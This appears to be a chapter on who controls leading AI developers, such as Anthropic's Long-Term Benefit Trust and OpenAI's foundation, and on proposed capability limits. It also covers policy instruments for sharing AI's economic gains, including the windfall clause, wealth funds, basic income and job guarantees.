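Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a shareholder-owned company whose founders hold extra votes. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is a non-profit. In 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. No leading AI developer is a cooperative.

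A mission has little force unless somebody has the power and a reason to enforce it. Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The users whom Mark's recommender polarised would have no claim under this rule. Courts also accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it.

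### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes two special shares that bring their holders no profit but keep control away from ordinary investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary investors have the other 49.9 percent, so the founders can outvote them even if all the investors agree.

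Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as ordinary investors' votes, so a deadlock would leave the decision to investors. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, but they could part with nearly all of these and keep their voting majority. That majority protects them from investors who want a hasty release, but also from investors who oppose one.

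The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at their company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover. The trust's share has no expiry date, though Anthropic can amend the trust's power. Even if that share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would have to follow the rules about the company's public purpose.

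Before the listing, converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as leaving the trust well protected from outside investors but letting the founders overrule it if employees support them. Employees hold a separate class of shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor.

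The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. It can appoint four of the seven directors, but in early October one of those four seats was vacant, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors, including the chief executive. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the rules at that time let the chief executive break a tie, so the chief executive would have decided any dispute that split the two groups.

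The trustees influence Anthropic mainly through these appointments. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit rule that management must let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The four trustees in October were the heads of a global health organisation and a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Trustees who cannot assess a model themselves have to rely on managers and outside experts, so they may have formal authority without much real authority.

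Outsiders could not examine the trust's terms until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published the trust agreement with its filing. Four days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, had described the terms as undisclosed, although the trust could fill the board and block important decisions. In this case, selling shares to the public made a non-market institution easier to scrutinise.

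### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI set out these powers in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state.

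These powers are broader than those of Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of directors and has no equivalent committee. But the foundation has more to lose by using them. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work, while Anthropic's trust would lose nothing in the same position. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

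To reduce this conflict, the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board and the committee in September 2026, and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

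The non-profit's control of OpenAI was tested before the restructuring, in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had an undisputed legal right to dismiss him, but it could not prevent employees from leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concern about safety.

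The committee's newer power to stop a release has had no comparably clear test. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. OpenAI was evidently willing to give up some revenue, but the foundation would face a real test only if the committee stopped a release that managers wanted. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each model and the chief executive or a deputy makes the decision, so the committee has to step in if it disagrees.

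Employees may be a stronger check than either board. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes a more recent dispute in which staff prevailed over one of the company's leaders. Employees' influence can support safety or weaken it, depending on what they want. Their influence also depends on managers keeping safety staff where they can learn of problems. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

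### Evidence from other industries

Economists have reason to expect non-profits to behave better than for-profit firms where buyers cannot judge quality. A care home that cuts staff may save money without residents' families noticing. If nobody can take the savings as profit, managers have less reason to cut staff.

Research on care homes gives this idea modest support. *Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, every statistically significant comparison favoured non-profit homes, while in three, all of them favoured for-profit homes. The pooled results showed that non-profits had about 11 percent more or better-qualified staff, and that their residents had 9 percent lower odds of pressure sores. The studies were observational, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of residents each type of home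 attracts.

Studies that follow hospitals through a change give better evidence about conversion. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not. They found that the converted hospitals' profit margins improved by 1.8 percentage points more, with no accompanying rise in patients' death rates. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, found that when California changed its payments for treating poor patients, non-profit hospitals pursued the new money as eagerly as for-profit ones did. A non-profit AI developer that depends on selling subscriptions could respond to the market in much the same way.

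Cooperatives treat their members differently from how conventional firms treat their workers. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) compared the two in Italy and found that pay in cooperatives was about 14 percent lower and more variable, but employment was more stable. Burdín (2014) followed Uruguayan firms from 1997 to 2009 and found that worker-managed firms were 29 percent less likely to close in any given period, after accounting for other differences. These results suggest that worker-owners protect jobs, but do not show that they protect outsiders. If OpenAI had been a cooperative in 2023, its staff would probably have voted to bring Altman back.

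Public ownership has its own weakness, because one part of government has to discipline another. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that public power plants and hospitals in the United States were about 9 percent more likely than private ones to break clean air rules and about 20 percent less likely to be fined for it.

O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that non-profits and democratically owned firms are more likely to meet people's needs and respond to environmental problems. The studies of care homes and hospitals suggest that the size of any benefit depends on where the organisation gets its money and who can check its work. None of these studies covers a developer whose products could harm millions of people who are neither its customers nor its staff.

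### Could people govern AI as a commons?

O'Neill and colleagues also propose governing AI as a global commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and fisheries for generations without private owners or state control. In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers divided the coast into numbered fishing spots. They drew lots for the spots each September and moved along by one spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. Monitoring took almost no effort because a fisher who found someone else in his spot complained immediately.

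In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tend to meet. Four are especially relevant to AI: a clear boundary around the resource and its users, monitoring of use, penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences, and a say in the rules for most users. How well AI meets these conditions depends on which part of it people want to share. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

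| Condition | Data | Computing power | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Possible for hospital records, hard for the public web | Good, because chips and data centres are physical | Good while the developer keeps them secure, almost none after release |
| Monitoring | Difficult once someone has copied the data | Fairly easy through electricity meters and chip counts | Easy on the developer's servers, very hard elsewhere |
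| Graduated sanctions | A warning, then loss of access | A smaller allocation, then none | A warning, then suspension, but only on the developer's servers |
| A say for users | Possible in a data cooperative | Rare, because owners and large customers decide | Rare, because developers decide |

Computing power is the best fit for shared ownership. As with a fishery, one person's use leaves less for others. A group of universities could own a data centre, share out time on it and reduce the allocation of anyone who broke the rules. Data can also be managed this way on a small scale. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, decide which research projects may use their health data.

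Model weights are the worst fit for Ostrom's account of shared resources. A fisher who takes a fish leaves one fewer, but someone who copies a model takes nothing from other users. The danger is harm to outsiders rather than overuse. Users of a model also lack a reason to monitor one another that Ostrom's fishers had. A fisher caught less if a neighbour overfished, but people who download a model lose nothing if a stranger uses another copy for fraud.

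O'Neill and colleagues recommend polycentric governance, Ostrom's term for a system in which many bodies at different levels make and enforce rules. They argue that it suits AI because AI is global, changes quickly and involves many groups. But Ostrom's later paper with Dietz and Stern, *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), found that people govern resources more easily when change is moderate, users communicate often and outsiders can be excluded with little effort. AI meets none of these conditions well, which gives some reason to doubt that polycentric governance suits it.

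A polycentric system, in which cities, insurers, universities and national regulators each set rules for the AI systems they use or oversee, could still be useful. They can learn from one another, and one regulator's mistake does not leave everyone unprotected. This works for harms that stay local, such as those from a biased hiring system, but less well for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a developer in a single permissive jurisdiction could release it to everyone.

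### Capital, states and rivals

Developing advanced AI takes enormous amounts of capital, and investors expect a return. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The 2025 restructuring replaced this arrangement with ordinary, uncapped shares. The non-profit kept control but gave up its right to all profits above the cap.

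Anthropic has kept its investors from gaining voting control, but they can still influence the company through the terms of their funding. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the trust's directors delayed a profitable model, Anthropic might miss a target and lose funding. In *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Mowshowitz estimates its total computing commitments at about $800 billion, six times the $131 billion it had on hand. Anthropic can afford a short delay, but it needs rapid growth to pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

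An owner can also work around a board set up to protect a company's mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements. American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings, according to Fortune (2026). In 2022 Unilever used its power as owner to sell the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales. Fortune compares the Ben & Jerry's arrangement with OpenAI's board in 2023.

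Public ownership would remove the need to satisfy investors, but governments also compete with each other. The United States and the Soviet Union ran their nuclear weapons programmes through the state and still raced each other. O'Neill and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who finds it absurd to let a start-up build superintelligence. He wants the American government to take charge, partly to stay ahead of China. A nationalised laboratory with that purpose might take security more seriously than a company does but still cut its safety tests short.

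An international laboratory could reduce this rivalry if the main competitors joined it. O'Neill and colleagues suggest CERN as a model. Each of CERN's member states has one vote on its governing council, and the laboratory publishes its results. But countries give up little by sharing discoveries about subatomic particles. Advanced AI has military and commercial uses, so members would have reason to keep their own programmes.

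A well-governed developer does not control its rivals. If one of the two developers in the race becomes careful because its trust requires it, while the other still rushes, the total payoff rises from −1 to 3. But the careful developer's profit halves while its rival's doubles, and over many rounds the rival could use that profit to hire away its staff and outbid it for chips. Outsiders would gain nothing from one developer's care if harm depended only on the fastest developer.

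### Agreed limits on capability

Agreements among developers could remove this disadvantage. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the limits would change over time, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

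They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is (2 × 8)^(1/2) = 4, the same as if it had given each of four possible words an equal probability at every step. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

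Perplexity takes little compute to measure, produces a single number and does not require new tests as models improve. Developers would have to use the same text and divide it into words or parts of words in the same way, since both choices affect the result. There is also no obvious perplexity at which a model becomes dangerous, so somebody would still have to set each limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Training a model to write working software, for example, can make it much more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text,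 so a developer could stay within the limit while its systems became more capable. The problem of measured and unmeasured work arises here too, with the developer as the agent.

Kaplan, like OpenAI, has a commercial interest in what limits the industry adopts, but the objection does not depend on that interest. Limiting computing power instead would be easier to monitor but would also miss a lot. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

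How well the measure works affects whether the agreement can last. In the repeated race, a developer that secretly breaks a promise to be careful gains 1 in each round until its rival finds out, then loses 1 in each round of retaliation. If a good measure exposes the cheating after one round, the developer gains 1, and two rounds of retaliation leave it worse off. If a measure that is easy to game hides the cheating for five rounds, the developer gains 5, and retaliation must last at least six rounds to leave it worse off.

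Better monitoring would combine several tests with inspectors inside the companies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. OpenAI's proposal also depends on other companies agreeing, and any such agreement would need to penalize companies that rush.

Companies could sign a contract to hold back their products, with penalties for violations, but such an agreement between rivals may break competition law. A government could approve the agreement, give inspectors a legal right of access and apply the same limits to companies that refused to sign. It could not impose those limits on developers abroad, so American and Chinese officials would have to agree on how to measure models and let each other check the results.

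## How could the gains from AI be shared?

An AI system can obey its operator, pass every safety test and still leave many people poorer. Suppose a town's translators do 100 jobs a month at $100 each. They could earn $70 for the same hours in other work, so each job leaves them $30 better off. An AI system then translates equally well at a cost of $40 a job, and competition brings the price down to $40. Customers save $6,000 a month, and the translators lose $3,000.

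Economists call the translators' loss a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches other people through prices. Korinek and Balwit give the example of AI systems that displace jobs without creating enough new ones, which lowers wages and increases inequality.

Standard efficiency analysis leaves out such losses because somebody else gains the same amount. Pollution is different because a neighbour's medical bill does not make anything cheaper for anyone else. Half of the customers' $6,000 gain is money the translators used to keep. The other half is a real saving, because each job uses $40 of resources instead of $70 worth of a person's time. The customers could pay the translators $4,000 and both sides would still be better off, but nothing requires the customers to do so.

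The analysis also assumes that people could have insured themselves, but no insurer covers translators against their skill losing its value. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when such insurance is missing, price changes can make an economy less efficient as well as less equal.

Who gains depends on who owns the technology. If one company controlled the system and charged $95 a job, customers would save only $500 and the company would make $5,500. The total gain would still be $3,000, but most of the benefit would go to shareholders, and the richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households. The translators would also have less influence over what gets made in a market. Ben owned only a tenth of what he and Ana had between them. If he lived on wages and AI cut them in half, companies would have even less reason to make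 what he needs.

### Jobs, pay and profits in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

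Between 2022 and 2026, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The losses came mainly from employers hiring fewer people, in occupations where AI tends to do tasks for workers instead of helping them. Base pay showed no similar change, although the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), notes that this measure excludes bonuses and shares.

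The figures do not establish that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of it opened before ChatGPT, and it is larger in this sample than in national surveys. The sample also over-represents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a less likely explanation.

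In *Generative AI*, which the Banque de France published in October 2026, French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in the hiring of young people on permanent contracts. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. Employers now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year in the most exposed occupations.

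Those 75,000 missing hires do not mean that 75,000 jobs disappeared, because young people also left permanent jobs less often. Contract endings fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. An occupation that used to gain 100 young people a year and lose 90 would now gain 72 and lose about 69, so it would still grow, but with far fewer openings. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

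Surveys of employers conflict on how AI will affect jobs. Banque de France (2026) reported in May that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster job growth, though growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI. Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, and no significant fall in their own selling prices. If those firms are right, they will keep much of what AI saves them instead of passing it on to customers. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

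Workers' share of American income has fallen, but much of the fall came before generative AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that it fell from 66.2 percent of nonfarm business income in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. A Federal Reserve official quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) says the decline began in 2001. By a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) expects 2026 to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

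American companies' after-tax profits, by contrast, rose from 5.8 percent of GDP in 2000 to 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a difference worth $2.1 trillion a year, as Baker (2026) calculates in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*. AI cannot be the whole explanation, because profits have grown faster in fossil fuels than in the information industry since 2019. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), similarly says that the economy's recent productivity gains predate AI.

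Redundancy pay and unemployment insurance help people who lose a job, but not young people who were never hired. A scheme that compensated only people harmed by AI would also need proof that AI caused the harm, which researchers cannot yet provide even with millions of payroll records.

### Six instruments

Broader schemes don't require a government to identify who lost out because of AI. Windfall clauses, taxes and wealth funds raise money, while a basic income, public services and a job guarantee spend it, so a government would have to combine the two kinds.

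| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | When it takes effect | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign | People or causes chosen by a separate body | When one company's profits become enormous | Companies refuse to sign or find a loophole |
| Tax on capital or AI use | Owners, and customers if prices rise | The government that collects it | Soon after it becomes law | Repeal, or companies shifting profits abroad |
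| Public wealth fund | Shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | Usually the country's own residents | When the fund has income or sells shares | Falling share prices, a court ruling or a raid on the fund |
| Universal basic income | Taxpayers or a public fund | Everyone, whether or not they work | With the first payment | Budget cuts, or inflation that erodes its value |
| Public services | Taxpayers | People who need the service | Once staff and buildings are ready | Budget cuts or staff shortages |
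| Job guarantee | Taxpayers | People who want work and cannot find it | Once public bodies have organised the jobs | Late wages, or a shortage of useful work |

### The windfall clause

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any extraordinary future profits. The amount depends on a company's yearly profit, before income tax, as a share of world output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives their illustrative brackets these values:

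| Profit as a share of world output | Profit at today's output | Share of this slice owed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that earned $200 billion in profit would owe 1 percent of the last $80 billion, or $800 million. One that earned $2.4 trillion, or 2 percent of world output, would owe $10.8 billion on the second slice and $240 billion on the third, for a total of about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

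The clause bases each company's payment on its own profits, not on the industry's total. A single company that earned $12 trillion would owe about $2.2 trillion, but ten companies that earned $1.2 trillion each would owe $108 billion in total, although workers might have lost just as much.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect some companies to sign because the payment will probably never fall due, while the promise could please staff and customers immediately and make heavier taxes less likely. Signing becomes less attractive as a windfall gets closer, so they consider the project urgent. They also acknowledge the proposal's weaknesses and are not very confident that companies should adopt it.

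One weakness is that a company might avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary, so the contract would have to count the whole group's income. The company might also sell its AI systems to one that had not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. Another weakness is that investors may prefer a rival that has promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could pay in shares and give new investors a prior claim on profits.

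The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. A company that rich might also have enough political influence to escape its promise.

### Taxes and public stakes

A tax can apply to ordinary profits and does not need a company's consent. A tax meant to raise money works best when it changes people's behaviour little, unlike one meant to deter harm. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that governments might take about 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. On revenue of $100 billion, that would raise $3 billion, or about $9 for each American. Such a tax would fall both on an employer that used AI to replace staff and on a clinic that used it to help its nurses. A tax on profits would avoid this, but companies can move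 profits to countries with lower rates.

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of citizens. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create one. The bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in the fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives the fund's estimated value as $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 percent would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 a person. The plan would also provide money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

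The fund needs cash to pay people. If the companies paid no dividends, it would have to sell 5 percent of its shares each year, and its value would shrink unless share prices rose by about as much. If AI shares lost half their value, the payment would fall to $500. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance funds such as Norway's. Norway invests its oil revenue in shares of thousands of companies around the world, so its savings do not depend on one industry the way this fund's would.

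Companies or shareholders could also challenge the compulsory transfer of a stake as unconstitutional, according to a Congressional Research Service report described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The bill would give the government votes and board seats as well, and as a shareholder the government would lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a profitable model.

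Even an established fund can pay people less than they expect. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators did not have to follow the formula in the law.

The Sanders bill had not become law by early December 2026. President Trump has talked with AI companies about government stakes, but IANS reports that no details were public as of July. Cameron notes that OpenAI and Amodei have published policy proposals. A US law passed in 2025 created one modest form of shared ownership, which is not specific to AI. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the accounts opened to contributions in July 2026. The money goes into funds that track American shares, so these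 children will own a very small part of any listed company that profits from AI.

### Cash, services and guaranteed work

If AI greatly reduced the demand for labour, O'Neill and colleagues would support a wealth tax and a universal basic income, partly so that people could still afford what AI produced. A basic income pays everyone a regular sum without conditions. In the United States, $1,000 a month for each adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. Taxing away the whole increase in the profit share since 2000 would cover about two thirds of that.

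Researchers have run several large trials of regular payments:

| Trial | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people, chosen at random, received €560 a month even if they found work | They worked about six days more in the second year than the comparison group, and reported greater wellbeing |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 | Those with the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week |
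| Kenya, from 2018 | Adults in 44 villages receive about 75 cents a day for 12 years, 80 villages had payments for two years, 71 had a lump sum and 100 had nothing | Early results showed no overall fall in work, and a shift from wage labour to self-employment |

Finland also tightened its rules for ordinary unemployment benefits during the trial, which makes the small rise in work harder to interpret. In Kenya, the lump sum and the promise of 12 years of payments led people to start more businesses than the two-year payments did, so how long people expect money to last affects how they use it.

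These trials show that most people keep working when they receive a modest income. They provide little evidence on how to pay for a national scheme, because outside donors or existing budgets funded them and nobody's taxes rose. Recipients could also still look for work. In an economy with few jobs left, working an hour less would hardly matter, but $1,000 a month would have to replace a wage instead of adding to one.

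Cash also helps less when supply is fixed. In another Kenyan trial, across 653 villages, one-off payments of about $1,000 to poor households raised local prices by only about 0.1 percent, because shops and workshops had spare capacity. But in a city that builds few homes, landlords could take much of a basic income by raising rents. Public services add to supply directly by building homes or training doctors. They also reach people according to need. However, a government has to decide what everyone should get, and a family that needs a car gains nothing from a free bus.

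A job guarantee offers paid work to anyone who cannot find it. In 2020 the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a job to every resident who had been unemployed for more than a year, and participation was voluntary. Researchers randomly assigned 62 people to start either at once or a few months later, and also compared the town with similar ones. Participants gained income and security and felt more socially included, but their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town almost disappeared. The town is small, so a national scheme would have to find useful work for far more people.

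India has run a much larger job guarantee since 2006. It offered each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, but officials often paid wages late or stole them. When the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced a better payment system, researchers randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, received it. The incomes of households in the scheme rose by 14 percent. Most of the increase came from other work, because private employers had to compete with a guarantee that now paid reliably. A guaranteed job could support wages in the translators' town in the same way, as long as employers still needed people. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, employers could let workers leave instead of raising their pay.

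### Can governments steer innovation?

All six instruments deal with the effects of technology that companies have already chosen to build. Korinek and Stiglitz have studied whether governments should also encourage inventions that raise the demand for labour, especially for low-paid workers. In their model, encouraging such inventions is worth more when the people who lose from new technology are harder to compensate afterwards.

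Suppose a company can build one of two tools. The first replaces workers, who lose $6 million while everyone else gains $16 million. The second assists workers, leaving their pay unchanged while everyone else gains $9 million. If a government could transfer money without waste, society should choose the first tool and pay the workers $6 million, since everyone else would still gain $10 million. But taxes and benefits have administrative costs and can discourage work. If more than a seventh of the money were lost in the transfer, the government would have to take more than $7 million to deliver $6 million. Everyone else would then gain less than $9 million, so the second tool would be better.

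Critics reply that governments cannot predict which inventions will help workers. AI makes this especially hard, because the same chatbot can teach a junior programmer or replace one. Officials who tried to choose which inventions to support would also attract lobbying, since any company can describe its product as helping workers.

Governments can influence the direction of research without picking individual products. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated that in the 2010s the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent and, after a series of tax cuts, equipment and software at about 5 percent. An employer could therefore save tax by automating a job even when a machine did it no better. Governments could narrow that gap, and public hospitals and schools could buy systems that their staff helped to test.

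Korinek and Stiglitz recognise a limit to steering technology towards assisting workers. Doing so becomes more valuable at first as machines take over more work. But once labour is worth little in most uses, raising demand for it brings little benefit, and society has to rely more on redistribution.

### Promises and enforceable claims

AI's owners could also share their gains voluntarily. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If their combined stake were worth $150 billion, the pledges would total $120 billion, about half of what a company earning 2 percent of world output would owe in one year under the windfall clause. But the founders would give this money only once and can choose who benefits, and a translator who has lost her income has no right to any of it.

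Earlier pledges have a mixed record. O'Keefe and colleagues report that Google said in 2004 that it would give about 1 percent of its equity and profits to charitable work, and did so the following year. The Giving Pledge asks billionaires to donate more than half of their wealth but does not bind them. The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of concentrated wealth, found in 2025 that only 8 of 22 deceased American signatories had met that target.

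A contract is stronger because somebody can enforce it. Under the windfall clause, the body that distributes the money would be a party to the contract and could sue. The company could not legally pay the money out as dividends first, because dividends have to come from what remains after its debts. But the parties to a contract can change it, as when OpenAI dropped the cap on its early investors' returns in 2025. Transferring shares at the outset is safer still, because the recipient does not have to rely on a later payment.

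### Sharing between countries

Most of these proposals would share the gains only within one country. The Sanders fund, for example, would pay only Americans. If an American company's AI replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the Philippines loses their wages and the taxes on them, while the United States can tax the company's profit. O'Neill and colleagues point out that AI also relies on poorly paid data work in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich countries capture most of the value.

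Many countries grew richer by using low wages to attract factories and offices. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could close this route to development for countries that are still poor, and that falling wages in rich countries could reduce demand for poorer countries' exports.

The windfall clause could cover the whole world because it is a private contract, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how to divide the money. The choice makes an enormous difference to the $251 billion in the example above:

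| Rule | What people would receive in a year |
|---|---|
| Equal amount for every person | About $30 each |
| Equal amount for each of 193 states | About 90 cents for each person in India and $130,000 for each person in Tuvalu |
| Equal amount for each of the 800 million people living on less than $3 a day | About $310 each |

The last rule would do the most to reduce poverty, but someone would have to identify the recipients and get money to them, sometimes in countries whose governments might seize it. The companies' home governments might also object to so much money going abroad.

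Past agreements between governments give little reason to expect that they will share the gains from AI between countries. In 1970 the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but in 2024 they gave 0.33 percent on average. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to let governments tax part of the largest companies' profits where their customers live, even if the companies had no offices there. That rule would have let the Philippines tax a small part of foreign AI companies' profits, but the treaty needed to apply it has never come into force.
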